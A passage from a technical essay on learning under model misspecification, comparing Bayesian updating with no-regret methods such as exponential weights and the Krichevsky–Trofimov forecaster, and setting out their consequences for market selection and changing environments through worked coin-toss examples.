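The explanation is much the same as for the classifiers. Models with many variables agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This matches the real pattern of noise, which no single model on the list can match. In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call it hypercompression when the posterior favours models that are individually much further from the truth than their average is. The average has excellent log loss, and they say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. But the average still predicts Y badly,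 because the individual models have the wrong coefficients.

They describe the experiment as "very 'evilly chosen'" and leave open whether real data cause the same problem. Tempered updates largely avoided the problem in their tests. Grünwald and Langford similarly concede that statisticians have mostly applied their method of turning classifiers into probability models to classifiers with real-valued outputs, whereas the classifiers they study output only yes or no. For decision trees, the usual method allows a different error rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger set of models.

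### Brittleness and the replies to it

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove a more general result in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. A Bayesian model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution, by some standard measures of distance, and still make the largest possible prediction error after any amount of data. They assume the quantities are continuous and the learner measures them with finite precision.

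For example, suppose someone records 100 measurements between 0 and 1, to six decimal places. If we take a uniform distribution and cut out the 100 tiny intervals in which the measurements fell, we move only about 0.01% of the probability. The new distribution is almost identical to the old one, but it gives the observed data a probability of zero. If we make the same cut in every model except those that predict some extreme answer, the posterior has to concentrate on that answer.

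This trick does not work on a coin, because giving heads a probability of zero would move 70% of the probability to tails. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan accordingly say in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

One objection is that nobody could choose such a prior by accident, because the cuts depend on data that have not yet arrived. In a later update on a statistics blog, Owhadi and Scovel agree that the worst priors depend on the data and "look nasty", but regard them as signs of a general instability. Requiring every model to give the observed data a reasonable probability removes the instability, but a strong requirement also stops the learner from learning.

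They also studied a version in which the prior is fixed before the data arrive. A tiny change to that prior, such as removing all weight from a small region around the true parameter, can decide whether the learner ever finds the truth. The statistician Christian Hennig replied in the comments that this should not worry a Bayesian, who would never give zero weight to the neighbourhood of a value that might be true.

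Owhadi and Scovel accepted this for a bounded set of parameters that includes the truth, where a prior that follows Cromwell's rule is robust. But they said their results suggest that if the true distribution is outside the model, even a smooth, sensible-looking prior is not robust, and that the problem grows with the degree of misspecification. Another commenter, David Rohde, suggested dividing the continuous scale into intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a coarse enough division restores robustness, though the learner then loses some ability to converge on the exact truth.

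Hennig's reply deals with the priors that looked most alarming, but the claim about misspecified models remains. The theorems show how bad the worst case is, but not how often similar cases occur.

### Checking and enlarging the model

Many Bayesians treat the list of models as a working assumption, which they test against the data and enlarge if it fails. Counting heads works well as a test for the coin. After 256 tosses, the 0.8 model implies about 205 heads, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A 0.7 coin gives about 179, four standard deviations too few. A learner who notices the shortfall at that point and adds new models has lost only about 7 nats.

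If the nearest model were 0.705, the same test would need about 133,000 tosses to show a gap of four standard deviations. By then the learner would have lost about 8 nats. Smaller errors take more tosses to detect but add less loss per toss, so the total loss before detection is about the same.

A test can reveal only the kind of error it measures. Suppose a faulty machine records every toss twice. The share of heads is still about 70%, so the data pass the test, and a learner with a uniform prior over biases still converges to 0.7. But the learner believes it has twice as much data as it does, so an interval that should contain the true bias 95% of the time contains it only about 83% of the time, however long the record. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) identifies this as a general problem: the posterior can centre on the nearest model and still misstate the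 uncertainty, and collecting more data generally does not help. Comparing successive tosses would expose the faulty machine, but someone has to think of comparing them. No test can check a model against data that the learner's actions prevent it from collecting.

Jewson also describes sensitivity analysis, in which the statistician repeats the analysis with slightly different models and reviews the assumptions if the conclusions change a lot. In practice, people often try whichever alternatives come to mind. More systematic versions are harder, partly because different models may not have comparable parameters.

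The learner can also enlarge the model before seeing any data. For example, it can give 99% of the prior weight to the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the remaining 1% to a uniform prior over all biases. The small weight adds at most 4.6 nats to the expected extra loss, and learning the bias adds about 4.0 more over 10,000 tosses. The total is therefore at most about 8.6 nats, compared with 282 for the original list.

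A larger model does not always help with aims other than log loss. Grünwald and Langford consider adding every mixture of their classifiers' probability models to the list. The posterior would then converge to the nearest mixture, but that mixture can classify worse than the best single classifier. Choosing classifiers directly by their observed error rate, plus a penalty for low prior weight, does work in their setting. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate. Jewson adds that richer models can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

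A learner can also recover from a prior weight of zero, but only by giving up Bayes' rule. Bayesian posterior weights minimize the models' average total log loss plus a penalty, the relative entropy between the new weights and the prior weights. Moving any weight to a model with zero prior weight makes this penalty infinite, so no amount of data can justify it. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) replaces the penalty with one that can't exceed a fixed limit, such as the total variation distance. It proves that the losses eventually outweigh the penalty and the weights concentrate on the models with the lowest loss, whatever the prior. A learner that gave the 0.7 model no prior weight could therefore still come to rely on it, provided that 0.7 was among the hypotheses it could consider.

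## How no-regret methods learn without a model of the environment

A no-regret method guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever process generates the outcomes. For the coin, one such method loses at most 7.6 nats more than the best fixed forecast over a million tosses, on any sequence. If 70% of those tosses land heads, the Bayesian with the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 loses about 28,000 nats more. (The coin figures and other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

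### Following the leader

Learning is possible even when an opponent chooses the data and can break any pattern the learner finds. Orabona shows why with a simple game. In each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the opponent reveals a number in the same range, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. Suppose the learner always guesses the average of the numbers so far, which is the guess that would have done best on them. After T rounds, the learner's regret against the best fixed guess in hindsight is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess. This bound holds without assuming that the future will resemble the past, because the number revealed in round t can move the average by at most 1/t, so the best guess so far is always close to the best guess one round later.

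This strategy, called follow-the-leader, fails when the learner has to choose between separate options. Suppose the learner guesses heads or tails and loses a point for each wrong guess. An opponent who knows the rule can predict every guess and show the other side. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while either always guessing heads or always guessing tails would be wrong in at most half of them. A single toss can change the leader from heads to tails, so the best guess so far no longer moves gradually. The same opponent can defeat any predictable rule. To avoid this, the learner can spread the stake over both options and shift it gradually.

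### Exponential weights

The standard way to learn without a model of the environment is the exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him. Before each race, he divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have done so far. He wants to win nearly as much as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend from the start.

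Suppose there are K actions, and each has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner gives every action a starting weight of 1/K and chooses a learning rate η > 0. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner divides the stake among the actions in proportion to their weights.
2. The learner sees the loss of every action and suffers the average of these losses, weighted by the stakes.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of each action by e^(−η × its loss).

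A learner who can't divide the stake draws one action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The guarantee then applies to the expected loss, provided the opponent acts before seeing the draw.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at 1. For any x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Applying this to each action with x = η × its loss, and averaging over the actions, gives

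(W after the round) / (W before the round) ≤ 1 − η × (learner's loss in the round) + η²/2

because no squared loss exceeds 1. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y, multiplying these ratios over T rounds gives

W ≤ exp(−η × learner's total loss + η²T/2)

The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of any single action k, which is (1/K) exp(−η × action k's total loss). The ln(1/w) bound for the Bayesian learner used the same step. Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

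learner's total loss − action k's total loss ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/2

Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term but increases the second. The best choice is η = √(2 ln K / T), for which the regret is at most √(2T ln K). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the bound in this form. The regret per round therefore goes to zero on every sequence as T grows. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, it is 118 with two actions and 526 with a million.

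Massari and Newton's learner, who is paid per correct guess, always guesses tails once Bayes' rule has settled on the 0.45 model, and so makes about 7,000 mistakes in 10,000 tosses of the 0.7 coin. Someone who always guesses heads makes about 3,000. A learner who applies exponential weights to the two actions "guess heads" and "guess tails" makes at most 118 more than that on average, and the actual excess is about 60. The weights depend on the payoffs themselves, so it doesn't matter that neither model describes the coin.

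Early work on no-regret learning was about games. According to Orabona, Hannan (1957) designed a randomized method for repeated games whose average regret goes to zero. Freund and Schapire credit Hannan and Blackwell with the first algorithms that do about as well in a repeated two-player game as the optimal mixed strategy. The player does not need to know the game, and the opponent may know both the game and the player's method. Exponential weights, which comes from Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), gives a stronger guarantee. Littlestone and Warmuth proved their guarantee for predicting yes-or-no sequences, and Freund and Schapire extended it to any bounded loss.

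### What the learner must know

The learner must know which actions are available and how large a loss can be. If losses range from $0 to $50, the learner can divide them by 50, and the regret bound is then in units of $50. If losses had no limit, one enormous loss could outweigh everything the learner had gained by learning.

The learner must also find out how every action would have done, including those it staked nothing on. A bettor can work this out from the outcome and the odds. A shopkeeper who sets one price a day can't see what another price would have earned. Learners who, like the shopkeeper, see only the result of the action they chose need other methods.

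The proof above uses the number of rounds T to set the learning rate, but the learner doesn't need to know T. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that with a falling rate, η_t = 2√(ln K / t), the regret is at most √(T ln K) for every T. The guarantee can improve if the learner knows in advance that the best action's total loss will be at most L. Freund and Schapire show that the regret is then at most √(2L ln K) + ln K. With two actions and L = 100, this bound is about 12.5 for any number of rounds.

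The losses need not be independent, come from a stable process or be random at all. They may even depend on how the learner has just divided the stake. The learner can start with equal weights and so needs no prior, though Freund and Schapire point out that the starting weights can act as one. A learner who expects action k to do well can give it a larger starting weight w(k), and ln(1/w(k)) then replaces ln K in the regret against that action.

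### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose each action is to forecast with one of the models p_1 to p_K, and the loss is log loss. When outcome x occurs, model k's loss is −ln p_k(x), so exponential weights with learning rate η multiplies the model's weight by p_k(x)^η. If η = 1, rescaling the weights to sum to one gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. A rate below one gives a tempered update. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents exponential weights as the extension of Bayesian forecasting from log loss to other losses.

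For this to match the Bayesian learner, the forecast must also be the weighted average of the models, rather than one model drawn at random. Each round then multiplies the total weight by exactly m(x), the probability the learner gave to the outcome. The proof no longer needs a limit on the size of the losses or its first inequality, which added η²/2 per round, so only the term ln K remains, as in the Bayesian bound.

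A no-regret learner and a Bayesian who both start with equal weights on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 can therefore make identical forecasts, in which case the lack of a 0.7 model hurts both equally on the 0.7 coin. The no-regret learner still meets its guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best model on the list. When researchers say that a no-regret method would do better on this coin, they usually mean a method guaranteed to do nearly as well as any fixed forecast, including those not on the list.

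A Bayesian can also compete with every fixed forecast. Easley and colleagues point out that exponential weights with a learning rate of one, applied to all possible distributions, makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a uniform prior over them. If some fixed distribution generates the outcomes, as the Bayesian believes, Clarke and Barron's analysis gives an expected extra loss of about (d/2) ln T for d parameters. Regret theory gives a bound of about d ln T without any assumptions about the outcomes. Since the forecasts are the same, this bound also applies to the Bayesian, even if the belief in a fixed distribution is wrong.

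The factor of two does occur for the coin. If all T tosses land heads, forecasting with the uniform prior gives a total loss of ln(T + 1) nats, while a fixed forecast that gives heads probability 1 has zero loss. After a million tosses the regret is 13.8 nats, compared with an expected extra loss of 6.3 nats when the coin's bias is 0.7.

### Why guessing costs more than forecasting

For general bounded losses, every method's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T. Suppose the learner guesses tosses of a fair coin. Every method is wrong half the time on average. But one side usually comes up more often by chance, and always guessing that side gives about 0.4√T fewer mistakes on average, or about 40 over 10,000 tosses. Every method therefore has an expected regret of about 40 over those tosses, so for each method some sequence makes the regret at least that large. With K actions, the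 best possible worst-case rate is √(T ln K), so exponential weights is within a constant factor of the best method.

Under log loss, the hindsight comparator gains only about half a nat in total from luck, because its gain per toss depends on the square of the difference between the observed share of heads and one half. In the guessing game, the gain per toss depends on the difference itself, which shrinks only as 1/√T, so the total gain over T tosses grows as √T.

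The learner can also combine forecasts better than it can combine guesses. Vovk called a loss mixable if, for some fixed learning rate η, the learner can always merge several forecasts into one whose loss stays within a certain limit, whatever the outcome. The limit is the loss at which e^(−η × loss) equals the weighted average of that quantity over the forecasts. Log loss is mixable with a rate of one, because the weighted average of the models meets the limit exactly. The loss in the guessing game isn't mixable, because equal weights on heads and tails would require the merged guess to lose less than half a point whichever side came up, and the losses of any guess on the two sides add up to one point. Vovk proved that constant regret against a finite list is possible only for mixable losses, and *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) extends this result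 to a broader family of methods.

### The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster

For a coin, a very simple rule competes with every fixed forecast. After h heads in n tosses, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) forecaster gives heads a probability of

(h + 1/2) / (n + 1)

This forecast is the share of heads after adding half a head and half a tail to the observed counts. The first forecast is 0.5. After one head it is 0.75, and after seven heads in ten tosses it is 0.68.

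On any sequence of T tosses, its regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight is at most

(1/2) ln T + ln 2

Orabona shows that the regret is largest when every toss lands on the same side. If they all land heads, the forecasts for heads are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on. A fixed forecast of 1 has zero loss, so the regret is the negative logarithm of the product of these fractions. It equals ln 2 after one toss and stays below the bound after that.

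The next table compares this forecaster with the Bayesian who puts equal prior weight on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It assumes that exactly 70% of the tosses land heads, so the best fixed forecast in hindsight is 0.7.

| Tosses | KT forecaster's regret (nats) | KT maximum on any sequence | Three-model Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
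| 10,000 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 283 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 28,169 |

The Bayesian is slightly ahead for the first 30 tosses because the average of its three models starts close to the truth. After that the KT forecaster pulls ahead, and the gap keeps growing.

The rule also works as a betting strategy. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) describes it as a way to end with almost as much money, measured on a logarithmic scale, as the best fixed betting fraction would have earned, even if an opponent chooses the tosses. After a million tosses, a bettor who follows the rule has at least 1/2,000 of what that fraction would have earned.

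This no-regret method is also Bayesian. Orabona proves the bound by showing that the forecaster is exponential weights over all possible biases, with a learning rate of one and Jeffreys' prior as the starting weights. Jeffreys' prior puts extra weight on biases near 0 and 1, so the forecaster loses 7.5 nats on a million tosses that all land heads, compared with 13.8 under a uniform prior. A Bayesian who never considered regret could have chosen the same prior and made the same forecasts.

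### Universal portfolios and gradient methods

The same idea works for investing in stocks. A constantly rebalanced portfolio keeps a fixed fraction of wealth in each stock, so the investor trades every day to restore those fractions. In Orabona's example, one stock never changes price, while another halves in value one day and doubles the next. Holding either stock alone earns nothing over time. An investor who restores a 50/50 split every day gains 12.5% every two days, which turns $1 into about $1,170 after 120 days.

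Cover's universal portfolio (1991) competes with every constantly rebalanced portfolio, for any sequence of price changes. It works as if the investor had put a little money into each of these portfolios at the start and left it there. Orabona proves that the worst markets for this method are those in which only one stock keeps any value each day, so a market with two stocks is no harder than the coin. With Jeffreys' prior over the portfolios, the bound for two stocks is again (1/2) ln T + ln 2. In the example with the halving and doubling stock, the investor is therefore guaranteed at least $53 after 120 days.

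With many stocks, averaging over every possible portfolio takes a lot of computation. Gradient methods take less because they keep only the current portfolio or forecast and adjust it after each round in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. Easley and colleagues cite a regret of order √T for simple gradient descent. Online Newton methods also use the curvature of the loss, which reduces the regret under log loss to order ln T.

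The methods that need less computation than the universal portfolio require an extra assumption. The slope of the log loss grows without limit as a forecast approaches zero, so Orabona assumes that daily price ratios lie within a known range. For ten stocks whose prices never move by more than 20% in a day, the regret bound over 1,000 days is 102 nats for a gradient version of exponential weights and about 29 nats for the universal portfolio.

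Even gradient descent and the online Newton method have a Bayesian form. Orabona shows that both follow from exponential weights if the starting weights form a normal distribution and a simpler function replaces the true loss.

### Low regret against a weak comparator

A learner can have very low regret and still forecast badly if the comparator is bad. Suppose a machine alternates heads and tails for a million tosses. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which loses 693,147 nats. The KT forecaster loses only about 7 nats more, so it meets its regret guarantee without ever learning the alternating pattern.

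A second learner could apply the same rule to predict whether each toss will differ from the last. This learner loses only about 8 nats over the million tosses. Orabona argues more generally that a single best prediction is a natural benchmark for random data from a fixed source, but may be a poor one for an arbitrary sequence.

The learner can protect against this by competing with more alternatives. If it gives each of the two forecasters a starting weight of one half and updates by Bayes' rule, its total loss on any sequence is at most 0.7 nats more than the better forecaster's. But someone has to think of the second forecaster first, just as a Bayesian has to think of the right model. When the best forecast changes over time, the learner can use fixed share or a similar method to compete with sequences of forecasts instead of a single one.

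## What robustness costs against a well-informed competitor

A no-regret learner can keep its guarantee on every sequence and still lose almost all its wealth to a Bayesian whose list includes the true model. On the 0.7 coin, the KT forecaster loses only about 7 nats to the best fixed forecast over a million tosses. But if it trades against a Bayesian with the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it ends with about a quarter of one percent of their combined wealth. (The coin figures and other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

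### A market in which the traders set the odds

Easley and colleagues replace the bookmaker with a market. In each round, one of S possible states occurs, drawn independently with fixed probabilities q. Each state has its own asset, which pays one unit if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. There is one unit of each asset, and total wealth is scaled to one. Every trader divides all their wealth among the assets, so an asset's price is the total amount of money placed on it. Traders ignore the effect of their own bets on prices.

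A trader survives if their share of total wealth stays above some positive level, and vanishes if it goes to zero. A trader who keeps betting nothing on some possible state will eventually lose everything. So a learner that picks heads or tails at random each round and bets all its money on that side can't survive, even if its regret, measured in wrong guesses, is low.

Easley and colleagues prove that any other trader survives if and only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. The proof uses the earlier identity between wealth and regret. For a trader A and a rival B, the logarithm of the ratio of B's wealth share to A's equals A's regret minus B's, plus a constant set by their starting wealth.

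In the first case, the gap in regret has no upper limit, so at some point B's share is more than 1,000 times A's. B's share can't exceed one, so A's share is then below 1/1,000. The same argument works for any multiple, so A's share falls below every positive level at some point, and A does not survive. If the gap also tends to infinity, A's share tends to zero.

If the gap never exceeds G for any rival, and N traders start with equal wealth, each rival has at most e^G times A's share. Since the shares add up to one, A always has at least 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^G). For example, a Bayesian with three equally weighted models, one of them true, has a gap of at most ln 3 to a trader who knows q. In a market with only these two traders, the Bayesian always keeps at least a quarter of the wealth.

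The published proof of the "only if" half covers only gaps that go to infinity, but the argument above also covers gaps that keep rising and falling. Such gaps occur, for example, when one trader always splits 60/40 on a fair coin and the other always splits 40/60. The logarithm of their wealth ratio never converges, just like the log odds between the models 0.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example. Neither trader survives or vanishes, because each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to ruin and then recovers.

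The theorem doesn't require anyone to forecast well. If every trader always bets 80/20 on the 0.7 coin, they all have linear regret and all survive.

### Why a constant factor is fatal

Suppose one trader's regret after T rounds is 2 ln T and another's is ln T. Both are no-regret learners, and after a million rounds their average regrets are only 0.000028 and 0.000014 nats per round. But their total regrets differ by ln T, so if they started with equal wealth, the first trader now has 1/T, or one millionth, of the second trader's wealth.

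The next table shows the same effect for the KT forecaster and the Bayesian with the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, when both start with equal wealth and exactly 70% of flips are heads.

| Tosses | KT trader's regret (nats) | Bayesian's regret (nats) | KT trader's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 0.24% |

A better no-regret method would hardly help, because the KT forecaster's regret is already close to the smallest that any method can guarantee against every fixed forecast. The Bayesian does better because it started with three candidates, one of which was right.

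If none of the Bayesian's models is right, the losses are far larger. A Bayesian with the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 is about 278 nats behind the KT trader after 10,000 tosses, which leaves it with less than one part in 10^120 of the wealth. Easley and colleagues point out that a trader's relative wealth shrinks like a power of T when the gap in regret is logarithmic, and exponentially when the gap is linear. A trader who is unsure whether their list contains the truth therefore risks a slow decline with the KT method and a very fast one with Bayesian updating on the list.

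### The simulated contests

Easley and colleagues illustrate the theorem with simulations on the 0.7 coin. Their no-regret learner chooses among models using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each model by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the model is tried more often. The learner picks the model with the highest score and bets exactly as that model prescribes.

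In one contest, a Bayesian and a UCB learner both have the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, of which 0.7 is true. The Bayesian drives the UCB learner out of the market because UCB never stops testing the wrong models. Each test loses on average 0.028 nats with the 0.8 model or 0.022 nats with the 0.6 model. The tests become rarer, but their total loss grows without limit, while the Bayesian never loses more than 1.1 nats in total relative to the true model.

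UCB is a weak rival to the Bayesian in this market. It is designed for learners who see only the payoff of the option they chose, but here a single toss shows how all three models would have done. It also bets on one model at a time, which loses the benefit of averaging them. Exponential weights on the same models can match the Bayesian's forecasts exactly, in which case no money would move between the two. Easley and colleagues say they chose UCB for simplicity and that the difference in regret rates matters more than the particular algorithm. That is true of the theorem, but because the contest uses UCB, it shows how much UCB loses by exploring and gives little evidence about no-regret methods in general.

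The same weakness probably explains why, in the million-round contest described earlier, the misspecified Bayesian still held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. By round 5,000, the Bayesian had lost about 140 nats to the true distribution. If the UCB learner was only level with the Bayesian by then, it had lost about as much. The KT forecaster, which needs no list, would have lost about 4.5 nats.

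If the UCB learner had the Bayesian's list of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, instead of one that includes the true model, both would settle on 0.8. But UCB would keep testing the other two models, so the Bayesian should win despite its misspecified prior.

In another contest, both learners use UCB. One has the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other also has 0.5. The learner with three models has an advantage at first, but later the two do about equally well. The standard bound on UCB's regret is proportional to ln T times a sum over the wrong models, and it is about 15% higher with four models than with three. If the actual regrets differed by that factor, the learner with four models would eventually vanish. But the bound is only an upper limit, and a finite simulation can't show whether the gap in regret stays bounded.

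### Do markets select for Bayesians?

Economists have long argued that financial markets price assets correctly because traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to traders with better ones. This is the market selection hypothesis. If two traders disagree, the one with the correct probabilities bets more on the events that are likely, so gains on average.

Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, traces the practice of ranking traders by relative entropy to Blume and Easley (1992). Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) later confirmed the market selection hypothesis for Bayesians who eventually learn the truth. The 2006 paper also implies that a Bayesian whose short list of models includes the true one drives out a Bayesian who spreads the prior over every mixture of those models. Easley and colleagues restate such results in terms of regret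 so that they also cover learners without a prior.

The hypothesis is often taken to mean that the only traders who survive are Bayesians and those who end up forecasting like them. In *Under-reaction*, Massari (2025) shows that this fails when the prior is misspecified. He compares a Bayesian with a trader who has the same models, prior weights and data but moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each outcome. Experiments have found this under-reaction in many people, and economists usually treat it as a bias.

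He first shows that the under-reacting trader never vanishes against the Bayesian, whatever the outcomes. With log utility and equal starting wealth, the ratio of the under-reacting trader's wealth to the Bayesian's never falls below the smallest prior weight raised to the power 1/γ, where γ is the fraction of the way the trader moves toward the Bayesian update. This floor is 1/32 for two equally weighted models and γ = 0.2. It is only one in ten billion for ten equally weighted models and γ = 0.1, but it does not fall over time. If the true model is on the list, the under-reacting trader also learns it exponentially fast, which limits the total extra loss.

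The second result is that the Bayesian vanishes if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than the best single model and the other trader under-reacts strongly enough. In Massari's example, the coin is fair and the models are 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian settles on 0.4 and loses 0.020 nats per toss. A trader with γ = 0.2 never settles, and its forecasts stay between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time. By a rough calculation, this trader loses an average of 0.005 nats per toss, so the Bayesian falls behind by about 15 nats every 1,000 tosses. The Bayesian vanishes in this example if γ is anywhere below 2/3. For the 0.7 coin and the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the threshold is about 0.43.

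One objection is obvious: the Bayesian could put a prior on all mixtures of the models. Massari gives three replies. First, if the truth was on the original list, the larger prior slows the Bayesian down so much that the under-reacting trader drives it out of the market. Second, some models, such as a regression and a forest of decision trees, may have no proper mixture. Third, a Bayesian who is certain that the list contains the truth sees no reason to add to it. The second reply seems the weakest, since one can always average two forecasts, even if the models behind them have nothing in common. The first describes a real disadvantage, though it is the same slow logarithmic loss that the KT trader suffers.

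Under-reaction doesn't win in every market. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, put four traders with the models 0.3 and 0.8 into one market:

- a Bayesian
- a trader who moves 35% of the way to the posterior
- a trader who averages the last ten forecasts of that under-reacting learner
- a trader who forgets everything except the last outcome and updates the original prior on that alone

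When the true probability was 0.6, the averaging trader took over the market, and the Bayesian's share was the first to approach zero. When the true probability was 0.25, which no mixture of the two models can match, every trader except the forgetful one survived.

The ranking can change again if each toss depends on the one before. Suppose a coin lands heads 66.4% of the time after heads and 41.1% of the time after tails. With equal prior weights, the forgetful trader's forecasts match these probabilities almost exactly, while averaging smooths out the changes a trader needs to predict. Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that learning rules have no general ranking under misspecification. The rules they found that survive in every case use information about all the other traders, which real traders seldom have.

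### What depends on the market

Slow learners are ruined only when gains and losses compound. Consider the KT forecaster and a bettor who knows the coin, each staking a fresh dollar on every toss at two-for-one odds. They divide the dollar according to their forecasts and set their winnings aside. After 10,000 tosses, the informed bettor has won $1,600 on average, and the KT bettor about $1.60 less. The early mistakes cost almost nothing because they don't reduce later stakes. Easley and colleagues make the same point about auctions and online pricing, where a slow learner may keep earning a profit indefinitely. Compounding can matter again if firms reinvest their profits or if past results determine future budgets.

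Falling behind also does more harm in this market because the traders set the prices and their total wealth is fixed, so one trader's gain is another's loss. Against a bookmaker with fixed two-for-one odds, a KT bettor can fall far behind a bettor who knows the coin and still become enormously rich. Over 10,000 tosses, a KT bettor who reinvests everything multiplies their wealth by about e^818, compared with e^823 for the bettor who knows the coin.

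Log utility links wealth directly to log loss because it makes each trader bet according to their forecast. Massari's survival results hold for a much wider range of utility functions, provided that traders are risk-averse, total resources stay within fixed limits and a trader's marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. But he assumes that all traders are equally patient. Bottazzi and colleagues show that when patience differs, survival depends on the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus their average extra log loss. A trader who always forecasts 0.8 for the 0.7 coin and saves 99% of their wealth each round therefore drives out one who knows the true probability but saves only 96%.

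Complete markets let traders bet on every disagreement. A market on a die might instead offer only bets on odd or even. In that market, a trader who wrongly believes that six is more likely than two, but assigns the right total probability to even numbers, loses nothing to a better-informed rival. Easley and colleagues name complete markets among the most important conditions for market selection.

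### The price of doubting the evidence

Robustness also has a downside when there is no competitor. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a learner who receives n signals about which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability, anywhere from one half (pure noise) to one. The learner chooses in advance how to respond to every possible set of signals. Regret is the expected squared difference between the learner's belief and that of an "Oracle" who knows how reliable the signals are. The learner minimizes the largest regret that any reliability could cause.

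After one favourable signal, the best answer under squared loss is 3/4. The Oracle's belief is 1 if the signal is perfect and 1/2 if it is noise, so the midpoint limits the squared difference to 1/16 in either case, and any intermediate reliability gives a smaller difference. Under log loss, the same reasoning gives 4/5 and a regret of 0.22 nats. Both answers can be overconfident, because the right belief is only 0.6 if the signal is 60% reliable.

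With many signals, the learner becomes too cautious. When the number of signals n is large, the worst case is a source that is pure noise about half the time and otherwise has a reliability of about 1/2 + 0.8/√n, which is 58% for 100 signals and 50.8% for 10,000. Because this weakening offsets the larger sample, the largest possible regret never goes to zero. Che and colleagues prove that the worst-case source weakens at the same rate under log loss, and for signals with any finite number of values.

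No single source behaves like this, since its reliability would have to change with the planned sample size. If the reliability is fixed and above one half, the robust learner finds the truth, but slowly. Its expected squared error after n signals falls like exp(−C√n), where C is larger for more reliable signals, while the Oracle's falls exponentially in n. Doubling the exponent therefore takes four times as many signals for the robust learner, compared with twice as many for the Oracle.

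If 70 of 100 signals are favourable and each is 70% reliable, the large-sample formula that Che and colleagues derive makes the robust learner 99.3% sure of the favoured state. The Oracle puts the probability that this state is wrong at about two in a thousand trillion. After 700 favourable signals out of 1,000, the robust learner puts it at about seven in a billion. That is close enough to certainty for most decisions, so the slower rate matters mainly when signals are weak or scarce, or when the decision depends on very small probabilities.

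## When the environment changes: slow posteriors and a minimum weight for every model

A Bayesian learner who has become sure of one model can take as long to give it up as it spent learning it. If the coin changes, the learner then loses a fixed amount per toss for all of that time, even if the new coin was on its list from the start. One repair is to stop any model's weight from falling too low. In the main example below, this cuts the loss from 549 nats to at most 19. (The coin figures and other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

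### Old evidence has to be cancelled

Easley and colleagues prove that a single change can increase a Bayesian's loss by an amount proportional to the total number of rounds. In their example, a Bayesian starts with equal weight on two models, a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one that lands heads with probability 1/4. The 3/4 coin produces the first two thirds of the tosses and the 1/4 coin produces the rest.

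Suppose there are 3,000 tosses, so the change comes after toss 2,000. Each head raises the log odds of the 3/4 model by ln 3, or about 1.10, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. With the first coin the log odds rise by an average of 0.549 per toss, reaching about 1,099 nats at the change. They then fall at the same average rate. Returning to even odds would take another 2,000 tosses, but only 1,000 remain, so the log odds are still about 549 nats at the end. Their standard deviation by then is about 52 nats, so there is practically no chance that they return to even by the last toss.

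For the last 1,000 tosses, the learner therefore forecasts heads with probability 0.75 for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25. The learner loses 0.549 nats per toss, or 549 nats in total. If the second coin stayed in use, the learner would recover at around toss 4,000, after losing about 1,099 nats.

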